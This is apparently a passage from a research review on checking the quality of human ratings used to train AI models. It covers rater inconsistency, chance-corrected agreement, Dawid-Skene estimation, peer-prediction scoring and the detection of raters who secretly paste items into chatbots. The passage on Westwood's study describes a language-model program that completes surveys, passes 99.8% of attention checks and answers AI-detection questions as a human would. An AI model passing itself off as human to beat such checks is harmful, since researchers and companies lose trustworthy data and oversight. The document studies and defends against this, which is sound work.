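The paper's most quoted result is that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This result doesn't use the matched pairs at all. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as child harm and privacy, keeping only the labels on which three AI models agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five requests, they calculated

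$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of the same rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers took this as a sign that the rater had weak opinions or none.

Li and colleagues made the requests in PluriHarms vary in harm by having an AI write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly dangerous, and then choosing a mixture. A careful rater might reasonably score five requests on one theme 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. Another might score all five between 85 and 95. If random groups of each rater's scores have a variance of about 1,000, the ratio of the five scores' variance to that figure is above 1 for the first rater and near zero for the second. The second rater looks far more consistent, but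 may only have reacted to the topic.

This could also partly explain why raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues took to mean that inconsistent raters are more permissive. A rater who scores everything on a sensitive theme near the top of the scale will have a low ratio and a high average, whether or not they read carefully.

To test the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed the label for 11 requests. Together these make 28 requests, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% came from. If so, removing the less consistent raters changed 11% of labels, not 18.6%. PluriHarms contains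 many borderline requests, and some of their labels would probably change even if a company removed half of its raters at random.

### Inattention or no opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain these raters' contradictions, because the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and score clear cases sensibly. Li and colleagues had already excluded eight people who failed at least one of three attention checks. The remaining 100 gave obviously harmful requests an average of 92 and obviously harmless ones an average of 7.

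Raters also contradicted themselves more on some subjects than on others. On two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% on two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. If raters had clicked at random on a fixed share of items, the two rates would have been about equal. Ghafouri and colleagues also found no separate cluster of bad raters, and age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

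This is good evidence against random clicking, but not against skimming. A person who glances at a question about a banker's degree can see that it is harmless. With the reactor requests, a skimmer might notice "ignoring alarms" in one and "maximize reactor power output" in the other, and score them very differently. Lack of knowledge would have the same effect, since many people don't know what boron does in a reactor. Passing an attention check doesn't rule out skimming or lack of knowledge, as Pew's survey showed.

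The classification of the 44 repeats can't settle the question either. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them partly by content. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they labeled all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. But someone who moves the slider without reading would also produce ratings of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking and that their categories are interpretations.

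A planned test could do better by repeating both pairs where one answer is plainly wrong and pairs of near-identical greetings. If a rater contradicts themselves on the plainly wrong answers, low effort is a likely explanation. If they contradict themselves only on the greetings, they probably have no preference, and the company should let them say so. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of a rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and say that 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough. That seems low, because by the earlier formula for duplicated items, 20 repeats leave a standard error of about 0.15 on the effort rate. Their own costing example, however, gives each rater 100 repeats for 2,000 labelled items, which adds 5% to the budget.

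Repeats also miss careless people who follow a simple rule. In a small student survey in *Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page* (2026), nine of 28 respondents gave the same answer to every question. Including them made some of the survey's scales look more reliable, but it lowered a common measure of reliability from 0.57 to 0.11 on a standard usability questionnaire that alternates positive and negative statements. Seven of the nine strongly agreed both that the page was easy to use and that it was unnecessarily complex. Swapping the two answers on a repeat, as suggested earlier, can similarly expose raters who always choose the same position.

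### Agreement corrected for chance

A company with several labels for each item can compare raters with each other. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), raters read pairs of messages that AI agents had drafted for users and marked whether each message leaked private information or left out something relevant. Raters agreed 78.4% of the time about leaks and 75.8% about omissions, which looks about equally good.

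Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if raters answered independently at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Raters marked only 16.5% of messages as leaving something out, so two people ticking that box at random at that rate would agree 72.4% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²). Kappa for omissions is therefore 0.12, compared with 0.56 for leaks.

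A rater who never ticked the omission box would agree with a randomly chosen colleague 83.5% of the time. The real raters agreed only 75.8% of the time, so ranking people by raw agreement would put someone who ignored the question at the top, even though that rater's kappa would be 0.

A low kappa doesn't prove that raters were careless. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa mostly to how rarely raters reported omissions. The raters also couldn't see the emails and records the agent had used, so they could spot missing information mainly by noticing it in the other message. They couldn't have identified what both messages left out, even if they had read more carefully.

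In ordinary comparisons each side wins about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50%. The 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT raters therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters corresponds to about 0.26.

### Estimating who is right without an answer key

Scoring raters by their agreement with the majority assumes that every vote is equally reliable. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method, now usually called the Dawid-Skene method, that estimates each rater's error rate and the likely true labels together. Raters count as accurate if they tend to give the likely true label, which in turn depends on what accurate raters chose. Because each estimate depends on the other, the method starts from a rough guess and improves them in turns until they stop changing, a procedure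 called expectation-maximization (EM).

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each compare the same ten pairs of answers. All three agree on five pairs. Cara disagrees with the other two on three pairs, Ann on one, and Ben on one. If we first assume the majority is always right, Ann and Ben are each 90% accurate and Cara is 70% accurate.

The method then weights each vote by the odds that the rater is right, which are 9 to 1 for Ann and Ben and 7 to 3 for Cara. Where Cara disagrees with the other two, the odds in favor of the majority are 9 × 9 ÷ (7/3), or about 35 to 1, so the majority has a 97% chance of being right. Where Ann disagrees with the other two, her vote and Ben's cancel out, which leaves only Cara's 7 to 3, so the majority has a 70% chance of being right. The same is true of the pair where Ben disagrees.

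These probabilities change the accuracy estimates. Cara no longer gets full credit for the two pairs on which she sided with the winner, and her estimated accuracy falls to 65%. After a few more rounds, the numbers barely change.

| Votes | Pairs | Final probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 5 | 99% |
| Cara disagrees with Ann and Ben | 3 | 97% |
| Ann disagrees with Ben and Cara | 1 | 63% |
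| Ben disagrees with Ann and Cara | 1 | 63% |

The estimated accuracy is 89% for Ann and Ben and 63% for Cara. If all her mistakes came from coin flips, Cara would be judging only about a quarter of the pairs carefully. Ten pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the arithmetic is the same with thousands. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each rater on each true label, so it can also identify someone who labels harmless messages accurately but calls most harmful ones harmless.

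Now suppose that Ann and Ben mostly pick the longer answer, while Cara opens the sources. On the three pairs where she disagrees with them, the longer answer contains a false claim that only she noticed. The votes are the same as before, so the results are too. The method assigns a 97% probability to the wrong answer on all three pairs and ranks Cara last, so a company that dropped her for her low score would lose the only rater who was checking.

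This happens because the method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If two people choose independently and keep agreeing, the best explanation is that both are right. A shared surface cue breaks that assumption. More data doesn't help, because 1,000 pairs in the same proportions would only make the company more confident that Ann and Ben were accurate. Cara would get the same low score if she had read everything and preferred shorter answers.

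Gold items can correct this because the company can hold their true labels fixed in the calculation. A few dozen gold items where the longer answer is wrong would lower Ann's and Ben's estimated accuracy and raise Cara's. Dawid-Skene also needs several labels per item, which preference data often lacks. Peer prediction, which scores raters by each other's answers, has a similar problem with shared cues.

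### Users who rate their own conversations

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies to their question and asks which is better. The user knows what they wanted but has no particular reason to read both replies. The company can't easily add gold items or duplicates, because the user writes the questions and nobody else sees the same pair.

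Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, proposed having two different models write the two replies. If people prefer the stronger model's reply with probability μ (mu), then a user with effort rate η picks it with probability

$$P(\text{picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is the coin-flip model from earlier, applied to a contest between two AI models instead of a single pair of answers. With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user who flips a coin on half the comparisons picks it 62% of the time. Cai and Li use an EM procedure to estimate how attentiveness varies across users. They combine that estimate with each user's choices to estimate that user's attentiveness, then drop the least attentive users.

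We can't estimate both μ and attentiveness (η) from the labels alone. If users pick one model 60% of the time, they may all be judging a fairly close comparison carefully (μ = 0.6, η = 1), or they may be mostly guessing on a very one-sided one (μ = 1, η = 0.2). Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ, but the error from such a small sample can noticeably distort the estimate of η. If μ is really 0.74 and the experts' sample gives 0.80, a perfectly attentive user appears to have an η of 0.8.

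A clearer gap between the models makes users much easier to tell apart. Separating η = 1 from η = 0.8 by two standard errors takes about 370 comparisons per user when μ is 0.74, but only about 45 when it is 0.98.

Cai and Li tested the idea with 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. The users chose the reply that a reward model scored higher when they were attentive, and chose at random otherwise. The researchers trained a language model on the choices, with and without the least attentive fifth of users, and measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained version.

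| Models that wrote the replies | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, after filtering by estimated attentiveness | Win rate, after filtering by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering made no difference when one model wrote both replies, because careful and careless users then pick each side equally often. This is the usual way to collect comparisons, so a company would have to change its setup to use filtering. Using a much weaker model also gives some users a worse reply than the company could have given them.

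Real users would be harder to judge than these simulated ones, who behaved exactly as the formula assumes. The method also assumes that everyone asks a similar mix of questions. A careful user who writes only in a language that both models handle equally well will pick each about half the time, and the company will conclude that they are guessing. If the stronger model also writes longer replies, a user who always picks the longer one will look fully attentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or questions by topic, which would help with the first problem but not the second.

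### Checking the reasons raters give

A label contains very little information, so a company can also ask raters for written reasons. Tamber and colleagues required an explanation of at least 12 words for each comparison, plus at least six words describing each leak or omission. For example, one pair of messages asked a logistics officer to arrange food rations for refugee families. A rater preferred the message that gave only names, family sizes and registration numbers. They wrote that the other message exposed medical details, including arm measurements, swelling and signs of severe malnutrition, an explanation that is hard to write without having read the message.

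The researchers had an AI model, Qwen3.6-27B, audit every explanation. The model scored each one from 1 to 5, giving the lowest scores to comments that could apply to any pair, such as "A is clearer and more helpful". It identified which message the explanation supported and compared this with the rater's choice. It also looked for conflicts between the explanation and the ticked boxes, and checked whether each specific claim about the scenario or either message matched the text, allowing for close paraphrases. The researchers manually reviewed raters with many flagged explanations and, if they confirmed that the work was poor, removed everything the rater had submitted.

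The claim check can catch a rater who pastes the same comment everywhere, mixes up the two messages or describes something that neither contains. An invented detail is stronger evidence than a short or clumsy explanation, which may come from a careful rater who writes slowly or in a second language. There was little evidence about each rater, because a rater could submit only six items. Two bad explanations would then make up a third of a rater's work, which is a good reason for the manual review.

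A rater can pass the audit without reading everything by mentioning one distinctive detail from the opening of each message. The reasons will sound specific, and all of their claims will be accurate. The audit would be harder to cheat if it also recorded where in the text the details came from. A company could then look for raters who never mention anything from the second half of a message. Zhang and Su require raters to quote a line as evidence, which makes checking simpler, but a rater can copy a line in seconds.

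The audit also checks whether a claim appears in the text, not whether it is true. In the earlier train example, a rater might write that Response 2 is better because it shows its working and gives an arrival time of 15:55. Both details are in the response, so the explanation passes, but the time is wrong. Such an explanation shows that the rater read the response but didn't check the sum. To find out whether raters verify facts, a company would have to ask them how they know, for instance by having them paste the sentence from a source that supports or contradicts the claim.

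Some of the help that Tamber and colleagues gave raters could weaken the test. After a rater submitted their first answers, the screen showed an AI-written summary of the information in each message, and the rater could then revise everything. The summary probably helped careful raters fix oversights, but it also gave careless ones accurate details to add. The screen also warned raters when they contradicted themselves, such as by preferring the only message they had marked as leaking, or when they saved an item in under 90 seconds. Honest raters could use these warnings to correct slips, but so could raters who weren't reading, which would remove contradictions that would have exposed them. A company can keep the benefit of both features if it saves the first version of each answer, audits that version, and counts how many warnings each rater received.

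## Raters who let an AI answer

A rater who pastes the prompt and both replies into a chatbot can pass most of the tests described so far without reading either reply. In the train example, a current chatbot would do the sum, pick the right reply and explain the mistake in the other one. The rater's label would match those of careful raters, and an audit of written reasons would find a specific, accurate explanation. If the pair came up again, the chatbot would almost certainly pick the same reply.

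These tests check for bad answers because raters who made little effort used to give them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* describes the old rule as "careful, coherent responding is good data" and argues that researchers can no longer rely on it. Harder gold items don't help much either, since a question that a current chatbot gets wrong will often be too hard for a diligent rater too. Interaction records help somewhat, since they can show a rater copying text or switching windows, but they can't show a rater photographing the screen with a phone.

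### AI respondents that pass attention checks

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building a program that completes online surveys without human help. It reads each page, sends the questions to a language model (o4-mini, from OpenAI) and enters the answers. Each run uses an invented person with an age, income, education and home state, and the program keeps a record of earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. It also waits for a plausible reading time and makes occasional typing mistakes.

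Westwood ran the program through 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. He also tried questions meant to expose an AI by asking for something few people can do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The program declined 97.7% of these requests, usually with some version of "I don't know". When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

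The experiment shows that a program can pass these checks, but it doesn't show that such programs are widely used. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between a person who gets AI help with some answers, a program that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and a program that keeps its own account on a survey platform. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. A program with its own account would also have to get past checks on identity, devices and past behavior. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, and another used to advise it.

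Raters who use AI may be the bigger problem for a company that buys ratings, because identity checks do little to catch a real person with a real account and a long work history who has stopped reading the outputs they rate.

### How many people do it

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early estimate of how often crowd workers used AI to do their tasks. In June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words, while a script recorded typing, copying and pasting. They trained a classifier to tell summaries that people had written for an older study from summaries that ChatGPT wrote of the same abstracts. The classifier flagged 21 of 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written when the threshold was an estimated probability of 50%, and 15 (33%) when it was 98%.

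People often quote the result as 33–46%, but that range comes only from changing the classifier's threshold. With only 46 summaries, the confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%. The keystroke records partly supported the classifier. It judged all five summaries written without pasting to be human, and it flagged ten of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the abstract. Pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use, because workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, often a phrase from the abstract.

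A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on Prolific, estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI on the same task. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because chatbots have improved so much since 2023 that a classifier trained on that year's ChatGPT would be unreliable on text from current models.

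More recent estimates for Prolific are lower, although they come from different tasks. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed keystrokes from 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025. The software flagged people who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then checked each flagged answer against its keystrokes by hand. About 9% of participants submitted text that they apparently hadn't composed on the page, despite measures to deter them. Keystrokes can't show whether the text came from an AI or from another person.

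For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted something for every open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests some were working together or one person was running several accounts.

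The rates differed so much between the two platforms that an average for "crowd workers" means very little. Both groups were also small (50 and 49 people), and the researchers had no independent way to confirm who had used AI.

Two studies from 2026 looked for programs that complete surveys on their own, with results that are hard to reconcile. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected programs in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk, but in 1% or fewer everywhere else. The detected responses were of poor quality and looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

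Prolific paid for the first study and built the detection tool it used. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool correctly sorted 125 AI-completed surveys and 124 human ones in a trial, but Westwood objected that outsiders can't test it. The second study's figures could be too high because someone half watching television may fail a test that a supervised volunteer passes. The 2.4% error rate would then understate how many real people fail online.

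None of these studies measured how often people let an AI choose between two chatbot answers, so the rate for preference data is unknown. Raters may be less tempted to use AI than people doing a writing task, because they only have to click, or more tempted, because choosing honestly requires several minutes of reading. A company therefore can't safely estimate the rate from a survey or a summarizing task.

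### Finding AI answers in text and keystrokes

Researchers often look for AI use by reading the answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Seventeen of them had rejected submissions, even though neither sign is reliable.

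Fast completion looks like an especially doubtful sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's data, suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Suspected AI users also did worse on a simple comprehension question, with 67.4% answering correctly compared with 90.9% of the others. This is odd because all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly.

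Most of this may be a difference between platforms. In Xu and Malkin's data, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 other participants came from Prolific. The keystroke study, which used only Prolific, found that flagged participants did up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the rest but answered questionnaire scales less consistently. People may hand the laborious open questions to a chatbot and click through the multiple-choice ones themselves without much care, which would explain both results.

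A rater could do the same by asking a chatbot for the written reason and choosing a reply at random. About half the time, the reason would support the reply the rater didn't choose, and an audit like Tamber and colleagues' could detect that mismatch. A rater who copied both the reason and the choice from the chatbot would leave no mismatch to detect.

The most convincing signs are specific traces of a chatbot. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's interface, and deleted it before submitting. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) quotes an open answer that began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Such traces are strong evidence, but a rater who leaves none may still have used a chatbot.

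Programs that operate the browser leave different traces. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished seven such programs from people better than technical details of the browser did. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine programs and found that no single check reliably caught them all, and that open-ended text separated them from people most clearly. Neither result helps much with a rater who gets answers from an AI but enters them by hand, and many rating tasks collect no text.

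### Asking raters not to use AI

In their follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues also tested ways to prevent AI use. They divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups, one for each combination of request (none, a hint or a direct request not to use AI) and obstacle (none, showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste). The table gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in four of the groups.

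| | Copy and paste allowed | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 24.1% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.8% |

Either measure alone made only a small difference, but the two together cut the estimate by a little over two-fifths. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was not a reliable check. Of the 31 who left very clear signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it, even though many workers with no such signs said they had used it.

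Trying to prevent AI use can also make the work worse. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those from workers who had been asked directly not to use AI kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Disabling paste prevents some AI use, but it also removes one of the best signs of it.

Xu and Malkin found the same problem, but worse, on Mechanical Turk. When they disabled copying and pasting, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Evidently, making AI harder to use didn't get some participants to think about the questions. No keystroke data arrived for 13.7% of responses, possibly because participants had switched off the script that recorded it. On Prolific, none of 50 participants were flagged after a simple request, but only four of 50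 were flagged without it, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Scoring raters by comparing them with each other

Keystrokes and writing style are no help when all the company has is a list of choices. Peer prediction scores a rater by how informative their answers are about other raters' answers, without a known right answer. One version, the correlated agreement score, works like this for questions with two possible answers:

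$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same question}) - P(\text{agree on different questions})$$

For the second term, the company compares one rater's answer to one question with a colleague's answer to a different question. These answers can match only because of general habits, such as choosing "harmless" most of the time. Subtracting those matches corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, so a rater who labels every message harmless without looking scores zero.

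Suppose honest raters agree on 80% of comparisons and pick the first answer half the time. Their answers to different questions match 50% of the time, so their score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Raters who all copy the same AI agree on every question. If the AI also picks the first answer half the time, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A company that paid by this score would pay the copiers more than the honest raters.

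Even a single rater who copies the AI can outscore honest raters. If the AI matches honest raters 85% of the time, the copier scores 0.35 against them, while they score only 0.3 against each other. This worry is realistic, because Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, found that GPT-4's choices in one preference dataset were more closely related to human raters' choices than two experts' choices were to each other.

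### Removing what the AI already explains

Zhang and colleagues propose that the company ask an AI the same questions itself, sort the questions by the AI's answer, and calculate the score separately within each group. In the group where the AI picked the first answer, every copier did too. Copiers therefore agree with each other on 100% of shared questions and 100% of mismatched ones, so their score falls to zero.

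Honest raters also lose some, but not all, of their score. Suppose they side with the AI on 73% of questions and agree with each other 80% of the time in both groups. They match 61% of the time on different questions from the same group (0.73² + 0.27²), so their score is 0.80 − 0.61 = 0.19.

| | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on any two different questions | Ordinary score | Agreement on different questions with the same AI answer | Corrected score |
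|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 61% | 0.19 |
| Raters copying one AI | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 100% | 0 |

The corrected score is higher when raters agree in ways the AI's answers can't explain. If two raters reject the AI's choice because it contains a false claim, that counts strongly in their favor.

Copiers score zero only if the company's run gives exactly the answers they got, but chatbot answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose each run gives the model's usual answer 90% of the time. Two copiers with separate runs then agree on 82% of questions, and each also agrees with the company's run on 82%. Within a group, their answers to two different questions match 70% of the time. Their score is the difference, about 0.12, which is still below the honest raters' 0.19.

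Zhang and colleagues prove two results that correspond to these cases. The stronger guarantee covers almost any way of cheating, but it holds only if the company's sample accounts for nearly everything that copiers' answers have in common with each other and with the truth. The weaker guarantee covers people who judge some questions honestly and copy or guess on the rest. It requires only that, after the correction, honest raters' answers have more in common with each other than copiers' answers have with each other or with honest raters' answers.

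They checked these conditions with five language models on two datasets. In one, five Mechanical Turk workers had labelled each of 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific. The stronger condition generally failed, because separate runs of the same model still had something in common after the correction. The weaker one generally held when the company and the copiers used the same model, but was less dependable when they used different ones.

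### How well the correction works

The datasets didn't record who had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the real raters with simulated ones. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the raters. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

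| Labels | Simple agreement | Dawid-Skene | Correlated agreement | Corrected for the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The correction helped little on the harm labels, where the ordinary score already worked well, but it helped a lot on the preferences. In the worst tenth of trials on preference data, the other methods in the table scored 0.43 or lower, so they ranked cheaters above real raters more often than not. The corrected score was still 0.77 at that point. Dawid-Skene does poorly here because people who copy the same source look accurate, as Ann and Ben did.

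At 0.85, the cheater still scores higher in 15% of pairs. That is accurate enough to decide who gets extra gold items, but not to dismiss anyone. The test also made detection easier in one way, because the simulated copiers and the company both used GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company that doesn't know which model its raters use calculate the score with several models and take the lowest result. AI answers to half the questions were usually enough to beat the ordinary score, and sometimes a fifth was enough. Like Dawid-Skene, the method needs more than one rater per question.

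The method has weaknesses that more data won't fix. An honest rater who shares the AI's taste on every question scores zero, just as a copier does. A few copiers who each use a different chatbot have less in common, and Dawid-Skene may find them more easily.

The guarantee for ordinary cheating also doesn't cover raters who form their own view and then combine it with the AI's. Zhang and colleagues call such strategies complex and impractical. Their example is a rater who answers "yes" if either they or the AI would say yes. But someone labelling harmful messages could easily do this out of caution, reading each message and marking it harmful if either they or a chatbot found it concerning. The rater would be diligent, but the labels would still depend partly on the AI.

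Better AI models could weaken the method further. In the example above, honest raters sided with the AI 73% of the time and scored 0.19. If they sided with it 85% of the time and agreed with each other as often as before, they would score 0.055, and at just under 89% they would score zero. The models Zhang and colleagues used, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are far behind current ones, so the 0.85 for preference data may no longer hold.

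The same correction could be useful against shortcuts that don't involve AI. A company could sort comparisons by which answer is longer instead of by a chatbot's choice. Two raters who always pick the longer answer would then score zero, however often they agreed. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but their theory applies to any shortcut the company can reproduce, and answer length is much easier to reproduce than a chatbot's choice.

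### Is AI help a problem if the labels are good?

Some evidence favors letting raters use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues found in their follow-up that summaries that looked AI-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the others. They warn against treating all AI use as cheating, and ask whether text written with a spellchecker counts as human. On a factual task, a rater who uses a chatbot to find a source and then reads it may do better than one who relies on memory.

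AI can also do much of the labelling openly. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled two preference datasets, and the researchers added targeted human labels for 6% of the comparisons in one and 7% in the other. Models trained on the resulting labels beat models trained only on human labels, which the researchers attribute partly to cleaner selection of the training data. On Bai and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's labels alone produced a model with a win rate of 49.2%, compared with 55.7% for human labels. On the other dataset, which contained summaries, the two were almost level.

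The main objection to hidden AI use is that the company pays for a human judgment and doesn't get one. It could have asked the AI itself, probably for much less. It also loses independence between raters. If three people each pick the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three copy an AI that is right 88% of the time, so is the vote, and their unanimous agreement makes the mistakes look certain. With only one rater per item, though, the copied label is more accurate than the rater's own.

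Accuracy alone can't settle the dispute. A more accurate answer is better when the company wants to know whether a program runs, even if an AI gave it, but when the company wants to know what people find helpful or offensive, a chatbot's guess is a different kind of data, even if it is usually right. In the follow-up, AI-written summaries were also much more alike than human ones, with a similarity score of 45.6% compared with 27.1%. Such data is most likely to leave out people with unusual views.

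Independence matters most when raters are supposed to catch an AI's mistakes. A chatbot that shares the trained model's blind spots will approve the same errors, and a rater who copies its answer records that approval as a human's. In a scheme like the one in *RLTHF*, the damage could be out of proportion to the number of copied labels, because humans judge only 6% or 7% of the comparisons. Raters who paste those into a chatbot remove nearly all the human judgment.

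A company can allow AI help and still collect human judgment by asking for the rater's own choice first, then showing the AI's opinion, and saving both answers. This takes longer, and a rater can still consult a chatbot before the first choice. But it gives honest raters a permitted way to use AI, and the company can see how often they change their minds.

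## Experiments on the errors raters miss

Attention checks can't detect when a rater reads every word of an answer, without using AI, and still approves a false statement in it. Some researchers have therefore counted how many known errors raters miss. They either planted the errors in the outputs or had other people find them by checking more carefully. Raters who were clearly paying attention sometimes missed more than half of the errors. Low effort explains some of the misses, but raters also ran out of time, didn't know enough, or trusted an answer because it was worded confidently.

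### False facts in a confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had AI models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, with a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers on Prolific then marked each answer for several kinds of error, and were told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked about 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

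| Tone of the answer | Raters marked as false | Researchers marked as false | Most errors raters could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column assumes that every answer the raters marked really contained an error. But individual raters may have done better than the column shows, because Hosking and colleagues collected about four ratings per answer and took the majority, so an error that only one rater noticed didn't count. If each rater independently caught 30% of the errors, a majority vote among four would catch about 22%, counting ties as half.

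The researchers' own figures are uncertain because, judging by the percentages, they appear to have checked only 50 to 60 answers in each tone. They also acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The fall in what raters marked, from 7.1% to 2.2%, is more reliable because it is based on more than 200 answers per tone.

These raters probably read the replies. In another experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues mixed in replies to a different prompt, and raters scored them below the genuine reply more than 97% of the time. Lack of skill doesn't seem to be the main problem either, because raters also missed errors that need no outside knowledge. Among confident answers, they marked 2.6% as misrepresenting the text in the prompt, while the researchers marked 19.3%. They marked 1.2% as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%, although the researchers may have applied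 a stricter standard for repetition.

The pay suggests that raters hurried. They earned 60p for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than 2 minutes 46 seconds on each pair. In that time they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error and look up any doubtful facts. Raters had no time limit, but those who looked everything up would have earned much less per hour.

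The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims than the confident ones, so their errors may have been easier to find. A cleaner test would put the same false sentence into a cautious answer and a confident one, and show each version to different raters.

### Crowd workers and teachers

If raters miss problems because they lack skill, experts should do better on the same task. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowd workers and three English teachers, who served as the experts, rate story fragments of up to 150 words on a scale of 1 to 5. People wrote 200 of the fragments, and GPT-2, a 2019 model whose stories soon become incoherent, wrote the others. Nobody planted errors, but a good rater should score the human stories higher for coherence and relevance to the prompt.

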